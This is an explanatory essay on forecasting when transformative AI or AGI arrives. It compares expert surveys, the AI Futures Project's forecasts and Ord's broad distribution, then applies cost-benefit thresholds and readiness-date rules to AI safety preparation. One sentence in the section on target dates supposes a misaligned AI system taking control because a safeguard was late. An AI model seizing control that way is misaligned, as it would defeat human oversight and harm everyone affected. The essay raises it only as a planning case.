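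Some technologies have also advanced in sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends examined by AI Impacts. Ten events each abruptly added more progress on some measure than another century of the earlier trend would have. Smaller jumps were common, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate in 20 of 38 trends.

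These numbers do not measure how often an ordinary technology jumps, because the researchers mostly looked at cases that somebody had suggested as possible jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this by starting from a list of 50 technologies, and estimates that about four of them (8%) would show a jump as large and clear as the ten that Grace counted. The estimate is rough, and its author suspects that it is too high. Hanson seems to be right that such jumps are unusual, and in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) he still called very lumpy advances "quite rare". But even half of that 8% rate would be too high for a forecaster to give the single-jump case no weight.

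### Why smooth progress can still surprise

The most important reply is that even if progress is smooth, the forecaster may not know how much of it remains. The many-step model gives a tiny chance of early arrival because it assumes that she knows how many steps are left. Suppose instead that progress is steady and takes 200 years in total to reach human-level AI, but she has no idea how many of those years have already passed. Every remaining wait from 0 to 200 years is then equally likely, so the chance that it is less than ten years is 10/200, or 5%, almost exactly what it was with a single jump.

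Hanson conceded in the interview that somebody who had no idea how close AI was would have to treat its arrival as fairly random, but he denied being that ignorant. People who had worked in AI for a long time, he said, had seen many kinds of problem and knew how much AlphaGo's designers had simplified theirs. He believed they were nearly unanimous that human-level AI was not close. If the field had taken this long to get halfway, he argued, it was very unlikely to cover the other half in the next five years.

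This depends heavily on the word "halfway". AI research was 63 years old in 2019. If it had covered half the distance, it would have needed another 63 years at the same speed, but if it had covered 90%, it would have needed only seven. Probably nobody could have told these two situations apart with much confidence. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* argues that eminent researchers all list different steps between present systems and AGI, and that none of them has built AGI. The Poincaré conjecture involved similar uncertainty. In hindsight progress was gradual, because Perelman was extending ideas that Richard Hamilton had developed in the 1980s, but until the proof appeared nobody knew how many steps were left or whether Hamilton's approach would work.

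When Davidson modeled AGI as a series of goals that researchers must achieve in order, the chance of success in the first decades of research fell, as Hanson's argument implies. But the chance of AGI by 2036 hardly changed, because he made no assumption about how many of the goals researchers had achieved by 2020.

The speed of progress is uncertain as well. If D is the remaining distance and S is the speed, the wait is T = D/S, so ln T = ln D − ln S. When D and S are both lognormal and independent of each other, their uncertainties combine as follows:

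σ_T² = σ_D² + σ_S²

Suppose σ_D is 0.8 and σ_S is 0.6, so the forecaster is about two-thirds confident that she knows the distance to within a factor of 2.2, and equally confident that she knows the speed to within a factor of 1.8. Then σ_T is 1. If her median is 20 years, this gives the lognormal forecast in the table, with a 24% chance of arrival within ten years and no jumps. If she learned the distance exactly and her median stayed the same, the chance would fall to 12%. It would approach zero only if she also learned the speed.

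This reply helps much less when the median is as distant as Hanson's. With a median of 139 years and the same σ of 1, the chance of arrival within a decade is about 0.4%. Raising it to 5% requires a σ of about 1.6, which means being unsure of the wait by a factor of five in either direction. That much uncertainty may be reasonable for a technology a century or more away, but Hanson could fairly ask for an argument. With a median of 20 years, ordinary uncertainty is enough to give a 5% chance of arrival within a decade.

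Disagreement between experts is another reason for a wide forecast. Ord argues that so many well-informed people have disagreed for so long that no one is justified in giving a narrow range of dates. To do so, a forecaster would have to think it very unlikely that any of the experts who disagree with her understand the evidence better than she does. Ord therefore recommends a broad distribution with a long tail of late dates, which gives some weight both to Hanson, whose expertise is in innovation generally, and to the people who build AI systems and expect them to improve much sooner.

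### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent research on language models tests Hanson's claim about small steps more directly than citations or locomotives can. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how much less computation developers needed to train a model to a given standard in 2023 than in 2012. They trained small models with various improvements removed, measured how much efficiency each improvement had contributed, and extrapolated the results to the much larger models of 2023.

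Gundlach and colleagues found that most improvements had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Two changes accounted for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale that counts every doubling equally. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and accounted for 72% by itself. The other was a better rule for choosing a model's size and the amount of training data. They conclude that progress has come more in jumps than smooth trends suggest.

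Earlier work found a much more even pattern. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) credited the transformer with only about 20% of nine years' gains, or nearly two years of progress. The disagreement is largely about scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with the computing budget, from about 77-fold at 2017 levels to more than 350-fold at 2023 levels. But the largest model in their scaling experiments had only about 29 million parameters (a network's adjustable numbers), so the larger figure relies on a long extrapolation.

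Even if they are right, developers obtained most of the transformer's benefit over several years, as they spent more on computation, rather than in a sudden jump. This supports Hanson's view that big ideas take effect gradually. It also makes it harder to judge how much progress is still needed, because an idea that matters enormously at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, and researchers could already have the next such idea without knowing it.

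The two groups disagree even about how fast efficiency grew in the past. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that it grew 2.83-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies about 2.1-fold. If transformative AI needed another thousandfold gain from efficiency alone, that would take a little under seven years at the faster rate and more than nine at the slower one. The future rate is even less certain. If the gains depend on ever larger computing budgets, then a shortage of energy or chips, or new regulation, would slow them. But neither estimate covers the period since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were worth another tenfold increase in training computation, and AI systems that help with AI research could raise the rate again.

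Opinion about how far AI remains from AGI has changed more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) listed overly high near-term chances as a weakness of Davidson's model, because the AI systems of the time were not nearly as capable as AGI. The criticism was sensible in 2022, and Hanson ruled out an early surprise for much the same reason. In February 2026 *Nature* published an article arguing that the best existing systems should already count as AGI. Ord, who mentions it, would set the bar somewhat higher but thinks the question is now debatable. AGI in this sense need not be transformative, but experienced researchers no longer agree that AGI is far away, a consensus Hanson could cite in 2019.

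Ord also reproduces a chart of forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, where the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. If those forecasters had known how far away AGI was and how fast progress would be, the wait would have fallen only to about 45 years. The other 40 years of the drop came from changing their minds about one or both. Some of that change may be an overreaction, but people whose estimate has just moved so far have little basis for claiming to know the date to within 10%.

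## What current forecasts say about the next five to twenty years

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, one of the shortest forecasts of the year. About six months earlier, the median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The two groups used different thresholds, and the AI Futures Project assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, but they also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

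### Medians that are still decades away

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about AGI timelines between 20 April and 11 May 2026. If we don't assume that AGI arrives this century, the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their median is probably in the late 2050s. The superforecasters' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047.

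Each figure is the product of two medians, which is only approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Here are three invented experts:

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Expert B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Expert C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
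| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

The first two medians multiply to 40%, but the median of the experts' own forecasts for 2050 is 27%. The two figures differ because Expert C thinks AGI will probably never arrive, but that if it does, it will be soon. If the experts who are surest of AGI also expect it earliest, the same person is in the middle of every column, and the product of the first two medians equals the median forecast. Real panels are probably closer to this case, so 40% is a reasonable estimate.

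The question was whether most panellists would agree that AGI exists, so they were also forecasting each other's opinions. They might take years to agree. Questions like this are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of an earlier one, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Respondents to the same survey also forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, a question closer to the definition of transformative AI. They used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is a change comparable to the rise of humans. On average the experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, a combined 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture within 14 years. The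 superforecasters' total for the two levels was 31.5%.

The 35% figure is surprisingly far above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. This may be partly because the 35% is a mean, which a minority of very high answers can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians. Experts may also think that AI could change the world this much without outperforming 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone planning for transformative AI should probably give more weight to the 35%, because it is unconditional and concerns how much AI changes the world.

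AI researchers gave similar dates in October 2023, when 2,778 of them answered AI Impacts' survey. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which implies a chance of just under 50% within 20 years of 2026. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* notes that the 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

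A much smaller survey in October 2026 seems to contradict these forecasts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Each researcher chose only one answer, so the combined two thirds is a share of respondents, not the probability they gave to AGI within five years. Someone who chose "three to five years" may still have thought ten years quite likely. Cybernews also used a less demanding definition of AGI, as AI that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. More than half of the respondents thought that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

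### Forecasts centred on the next few years

The AI Futures Project publishes its members' forecasts separately. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave dates for an Automated Coder, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. An Automated Coder would not be transformative in itself, but they expect it to speed up AI research.

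| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, but the dates in the last column differ by 40 years. All three forecasters started from the same computer model and then adjusted its output. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%, partly to allow for obstacles he had not thought of. Lifland lengthened his forecast for similar reasons. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods had given him nearly the same date. One extrapolated the length of the coding tasks AI can finish, another extrapolated how much AI speeds up engineers, and the third used AI companies' revenue. Because he chose the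 inputs for all three, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

These dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Before August the group had not made this clear, and only some members had assumed it, so comparisons with its older forecasts are a little uncertain. Still, the forecasts have clearly moved earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had already moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 in the first months of the year.

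A larger change followed in November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November METR published their estimate that AI was improving there about twice as fast as in the past. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

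All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Most of the simple trends the group extrapolated reached this point between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. In its model's simulated runs where AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, the median was February 2027. That result depends heavily on METR's estimate of the speedup, because few runs matched it. When the group also required runs to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the predicted dates became later.

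Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, saying it could help competitors. A few days later OpenAI released more detailed data about its own research, which showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Both results could be right if AI helps Anthropic's research more than OpenAI's, but one company's redacted figures are weak grounds for moving a forecast by three years.

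Naam objects more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messy. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* is closer to the AI Futures Project's. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless somebody slows development down.

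The Metaculus forecast is also among the shorter ones, since the average expected wait for AGI there had fallen to about five years. If that average is a median, it means a 50% chance of AGI within five years, but it doesn't give the probability for ten or twenty years. The average can also change when different people take part, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individuals instead. It shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

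### The case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose between the short forecasts and the long ones. His main example is a forecast Kokotajlo published earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. So Kokotajlo, who is famous for short timelines, thought there was a one in ten chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

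Ord divided the forecast by US presidential term. The last column below adds the chance of arrival in each term if it has not happened by the start of that term.

| Term | Chance of arrival | Chance if it has not arrived before |
|---|---|---|
| Ending January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| Later or never | 24% | |

The second term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for it would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands the curve and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this conclusion undersells the forecast but is a better summary than "four years".

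Ord gives transformative AI, in his loose sense of the term, about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. The median is about four times as far away as the near end of the interval, and the far end is about eight times as far away as the median. These ratios would be equal in a lognormal forecast, so his forecast has a longer late tail than a lognormal one.

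Ord gives two reasons for such a broad range. First, experts have long disagreed, and they come from such different fields that nobody is in a good position to judge all of their evidence. Second, most forecasters already have broad distributions when they write them out in full. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart but their distributions overlapped a great deal, and Ord suggests that averaging the three would be a reasonable choice for a planner.

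When a planner averages forecasts, a single forecast of early arrival can keep the average chance well above zero. Kokotajlo's forecast in the table puts the chance of arrival by January 2033 at 63%. A planner who gives it a quarter of the weight gets a chance of at least about 16%, even if every other forecaster thinks arrival by then is impossible. To get below 5%, the planner would have to give Kokotajlo's forecast less than one twelfth of the weight.

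Ord's point about forecasters' own distributions has weakened since he made it. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an Automated Coder was a little over three years wide, which is no longer broad. That forecast is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because it used an easier threshold and assumed that nobody slows AI down. Kokotajlo still has reason to widen his distribution, because other well-informed people still expect AGI to take decades.

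The next table restates the forecasts for AGI and transformative AI as chances of arrival within about five, ten and twenty years. Where a forecaster gave no figure for a date, the table shows the nearest figures on either side, so a range such as 20–50% means only that the chance is somewhere in that range.

| Forecaster | Threshold | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
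| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | under 20% | under 20% | 20–40% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI better than people at every task | 10–50% | 10–50% | just under 50% |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | about 20% | 20–50% | 50–90% |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50–63% | about 76% | 76–90% |

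### How *AI 2027* became a prediction for one year

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the AI Futures Project began writing its scenario, which gave the scenario its name. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but the scenario kept its dates because changing them in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The scenario was meant to represent his view rather than a compromise between the authors. Lifland's median for AGI was about 2031. He expected a superhuman coder in 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as AI that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

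When Kokotajlo and Lifland announced the scenario, they wrote that they were highly uncertain. But the title contained a single year, and many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Far more people heard the title than looked up the authors' probabilities.

Detailed scenarios tend to predict events too early, even when they are carefully written. Suppose a project has seven stages, each with a 10% chance of a year's delay. It has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of finishing with no delay and a 37% chance of exactly one delay. Finishing on schedule is the most likely single outcome, so an author would naturally choose it for the scenario, but the project has a 52% chance of being late. To match the median finish date, the author would have to invent a delay at a particular stage, and a delay at any given stage is unlikely.

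One of the co-authors has defended using the most likely year, as long as it is not far out in the tail of the forecast and the authors are open about the choice. Dated events also give readers something specific to criticise, and an early story warns them that a serious risk could come sooner than they expect. The dates also let the authors check their forecast against events. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. If they continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. By November, after METR's report, the project thought that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

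The main argument against naming a year is that most people treat it as a deadline. Ord expects some of them to dismiss the authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI, when 2027 comes and the predicted events have not happened. A story set in 2029 or 2030 would have stayed relevant for longer, and most readers would still have found those dates alarmingly soon. This objection seems stronger against the title than against the scenario, which could have kept its dates under another name. The group is now forecasting 2027 again, so if the predicted events don't happen that year, critics will be able to say the group was wrong twice.

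### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast that gives transformative AI a median of 2038 or 2050, but many predictions about test scores, revenue and jobs can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of these predictions, including his own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies.

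The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, published in 2026, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated it.

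Forecasts made only months ahead have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already announced a result of 3.1 hours.

Prominent people, by contrast, have often publicly predicted AI advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five such predictions by September 2026, and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its results do not show how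 accurate forecasters are in general. They are consistent with Todd's finding that what company leaders promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

Kokotajlo has one of the better long-range forecasting records. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, and *Introducing AI 2027* says it could pass for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed.

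These results are a reason to expect transformative AI somewhat sooner than the panel's medians, but they do not justify replacing those medians with the AI Futures Project's. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. The panel may have underestimated how quickly AI would master tests but still be right about how long it will then take to do nearly everybody's job. Its members have begun to adjust their forecasts. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's effect by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

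### Putting a distribution into words

Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that ten to twenty years is more likely. Both are right on Ord's own forecast. The first person emphasizes early arrival because of how much it would matter, while the second considers only which dates are more likely.

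Giving a single year hides how uncertain a forecast is. Ord thinks that almost everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five. It is better to give the dates for a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, much as American universities report the range of the middle half of their students' test scores. But many listeners may find three dates more confusing than one. Chances by presidential term are easier to follow, at least for Americans, because people already know how much can change between one president and the next.

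In conversation, these forecasts may have to be reduced to one sentence with two dates. Ord has suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters cannot rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. The first claim fairly summarizes nearly every forecast here. The second fits the forecasts of Ord and the AI Futures Project, but the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. A more accurate sentence would be that leading forecasters cannot rule out transformative AI before 2030 and disagree about whether it is likely before 2040.

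## How high the probability must be for action to pay

Preparing for transformative AI is worthwhile if the chance of arrival before 2040 is above a minimum, which depends on what the preparation costs and how much good it would do. A planner therefore doesn't need to decide whether arrival by then is likely. The minimum may be below 1% for cheap and effective work, while some other work would waste money even if arrival were certain.

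### The action threshold

Suppose that a project helps only if transformative AI arrives within a certain window, such as the next 20 years. The project is worth doing if

p × d × V > c

Here p is the probability of arrival within the window, and d is the amount by which the project lowers the chance of a bad outcome if arrival comes then. V is the loss that the bad outcome would cause, and c is the cost of the project. Dividing both sides by d × V gives the *action threshold*, the lowest probability of arrival at which the project pays:

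p* = c / (d × V)

Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and might help prevent a loss of $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. Lowering the chance of that loss by 1 in 100,000 would be worth $1 billion if transformative AI arrives in time, so the programme breaks even if the probability of such an arrival is 10%. Lowering it by only 1 in a million would be worth $100 million, so the programme would break even only if arrival in time were certain.

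| Reduction in the chance of a bad outcome | Threshold if the loss is $100 trillion | Threshold if the loss is $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | never worth it | 100% |

The threshold is 50% only if the project's value on early arrival would be exactly twice its cost, which would be a coincidence. A funder who acted only when early arrival was more likely than not would turn down the first version of the programme at a 40% chance, even though it would cost $100 million and do $400 million of good on average.

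The table also shows that a project's effectiveness matters as much as the stakes. Overestimating d by a factor of ten makes the threshold ten times too low, just as overestimating V would. But V is much easier to estimate. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so by that figure the deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion. Nobody has a comparable figure for d, and nobody will ever observe a reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the chance of something that happens at most once.

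A funder can only estimate d by breaking it into parts. The earlier illustration of Open Philanthropy's position assumed a 5% chance of a catastrophe if AI arrives, a 20% chance that the whole field prevents it, and a funder who supplies a twentieth of the effort. That makes d 1 in 2,000, which gives a $100 million programme a threshold of 0.2%. If the field's chance of success is 1% instead of 20%, the threshold rises to 4%. Two people who agree about the date and the stakes can easily disagree this much about how likely research is to work.

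Making V enormous, for example by counting everyone who might live in the distant future, lowers the threshold almost to zero for nearly any project, including very bad ones. Shulman and Thornley object to a similar argument by longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. They point out that it would require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices for a small reduction in risk, so a democratic government could not base its policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

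Some projects would also do good if AI arrived later or never did. If the $100 million programme produced $60 million of benefits regardless, the expected benefits from early arrival would need to cover only the remaining $40 million of its cost, and the probability of early arrival needed to break even would fall from 10% to 4%.

### Weather forecasts and volcanoes

Meteorologists have long used a simpler version of this rule, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Someone can pay C for protection against bad weather, or go without and lose L if it comes. If the probability of bad weather is p, going without costs p × L on average, so protection is worth buying when p is greater than C/L. Palmer and Richardson explain in *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, that if protection costs a tenth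 of the loss, people should protect themselves whenever the forecast gives more than a 10% chance of bad weather.

Acting can be worthwhile even at a very low probability if it costs far less than the loss it would prevent. A city that can avoid a $1 million loss by paying its snow crews $4,000 in overtime should call them in whenever the chance of snow is above 0.4%. On most of those nights it will not snow and the overtime will be wasted, but the city will still save money over many winters.

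Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check the rule against past cases, as they could with winters. This makes d harder to estimate, but it doesn't obviously change how a planner should weigh a given chance of a given loss. A funder that backs many unrelated projects, each unlikely to succeed, can still expect some of them to succeed.

The weather rule assumes that protection always works. If it prevents only a fraction d of the loss, the threshold becomes C/(d × L), which is the same formula as before. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, use this version to ask when the authorities should evacuate the area around Vesuvius. Their formula, from Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, needs three numbers:

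- The cost of an evacuation. Three months away from home costs about €8,000 per person in lost output.
- The value of a life. Italy had offered families near the volcano €30,000 to move away, or about €8,600 per person. Long-term residents have about a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implies a value of about €860,000 per life, which Marzocchi and Woo round down to €800,000.
- The share of evacuees who would otherwise die. In simulations, one flow of hot gas and ash covers 10–20% of the surrounding area, and they use 10%.

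Evacuating costs 1% of the value of a life per person and would save one evacuee in ten if the volcano erupted, so it is worthwhile when the chance of an eruption is above 0.01/0.1, or 10%. With the American value of life, the threshold would be around 1%. Scientists may not want to call for an evacuation at a 5% or 10% chance, since it would probably be a false alarm, but the people living below the volcano may find that risk intolerable.

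Ord uses a volcano to make a similar point about AI. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting in the next year. The experts also consider it credible that there will be no eruption, so the mayor carries on as if there will be none. Ord thinks this would be irresponsible, and that ministers who pick whichever AI timeline suits them make the same mistake. (He happens to give transformative AI about the same chance of arriving within five years.)

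He is right that the mayor should do something, but the choice of action depends on more than the 20% chance. Keeping everyone away for a year would cost four times as much as a three-month evacuation. On Marzocchi and Woo's figures, that raises the probability needed to justify it to 40%, or to 20% if the eruption would kill a fifth of those who stayed. So the mayor probably should not empty the town for a year. Planning the evacuation, reserving buses and putting the emergency services on alert cost much less, and a 20% chance easily justifies them. Likewise, a forecast probability of transformative AI may be high enough to justify a research programme but far too low to justify shutting down an industry.

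### The best date to be ready

The threshold determines whether to act. A planner who decides to act also needs a target date, and the median, which people commonly use, is the best choice only in a special case.

Suppose that each year of being ready too early costs a, perhaps the salaries of a team with nothing to do yet, and that each year of being ready too late costs b. Now consider moving the target date back by one year. If transformative AI has already arrived by then, which has probability F, the delay costs b. If it has not, the delay saves a. The best date, r*, is where these balance:

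b × F(r*) = a × [1 − F(r*)], so F(r*) = a / (a + b)

If being a year late is as bad as being a year early, the median is the right target. If it is nine times as bad, the right target is the 10th percentile. Shopkeepers reason the same way when they order newspapers, because an unsold copy and a disappointed customer cost them different amounts.

The next table applies the rule to the three forecasts that share a median of 20 years.

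| Cost of a year late | Best percentile | Constant hazard rate | Lognormal, σ = 1 | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a year early | 50th | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 3 times as much | 25th | 8.3 years | 10.2 years | 17.3 years |
| 9 times as much | 10th | 3.0 years | 5.6 years | 14.9 years |
| 99 times as much | 1st | 0.3 years | 2.0 years | 10.7 years |

With the lognormal forecast and b = 9a, the planner should aim to be ready in about five and a half years, even though her median for arrival is 20 years away. Published forecasts give similar gaps between the target date and the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, with a median in the late 2050s. Someone who accepted their forecast and thought being late was four times as bad as being early should aim to be ready by 2039. On Ord's forecast, which has a median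 of 2038, a planner with b = 9a should aim to be ready in about three years.

Gneiting (2009) shows in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the best single number to take from a forecast depends on how the loss from an error grows with its size. When the loss rises in proportion to the error, the best number is a percentile. He argues that it makes little sense to score a forecast unless the forecaster was told beforehand either which number to give or how errors would count. By the same reasoning, a planner who asks an expert for a date should say what she wants it for. A finance ministry that loses about as much by reforming taxes a year late as a year early can use the median, but the median is too late for someone who has to finish a safety measure before dangerous systems exist.

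However, the loss from being late does not always grow in proportion to the delay. If a misaligned AI system takes control because a safeguard was not ready, it hardly matters whether the safeguard was one year late or ten. When the loss is a fixed amount K, putting off readiness by a year saves a but loses K if AI arrives during that year. The planner should therefore wait only while the hazard rate is below a/K, which is the weather rule applied one year at a time. If K is 100 times a, she should be ready once the hazard rate reaches 1%, which happens in about a year and a half under the lognormal forecast. With a constant hazard rate of 3.4%, she should be ready now.

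Other assumptions give a later date. If losses grow with the square of the error, equally in both directions, Gneiting's result makes the mean the best date. The mean of the lognormal forecast is 33 years away, because the small chance of very late arrival raises it a lot. Squared loss seems a poor description of being early, since a team that has waited 30 years will have found other work long before, and the loss from each extra year probably falls. And if the preparation takes ten years, it can't be finished by a target date five and a half years away, so the rule implies only that work should start at once.

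### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The threshold formula applies to one project at a time. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a whole country should spend. He first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics, but the Covid-19 pandemic changed his mind. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it infected, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade.

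In his model, AI may kill everyone at the end of a period of T years, and people can give up some of their consumption during that period to make this less likely. His baseline assumptions are:

- The chance of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything, and the period lasts ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
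- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The 1% chance of extinction already includes the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives within the period. For example, a 20% chance of arrival and a 5% chance of extinction if it arrives would give 1%.

On these assumptions, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls from 15.8% to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 10.2% if the period is 20 years. It rises to 29.5% if the model gives some weight to one future generation. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average best share was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs justified spending at least 1%. In an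 interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said that 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year and that nobody needs to think disaster is 90% likely before acting.

The best spending level was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline, the best level falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero if spending is five times less effective.

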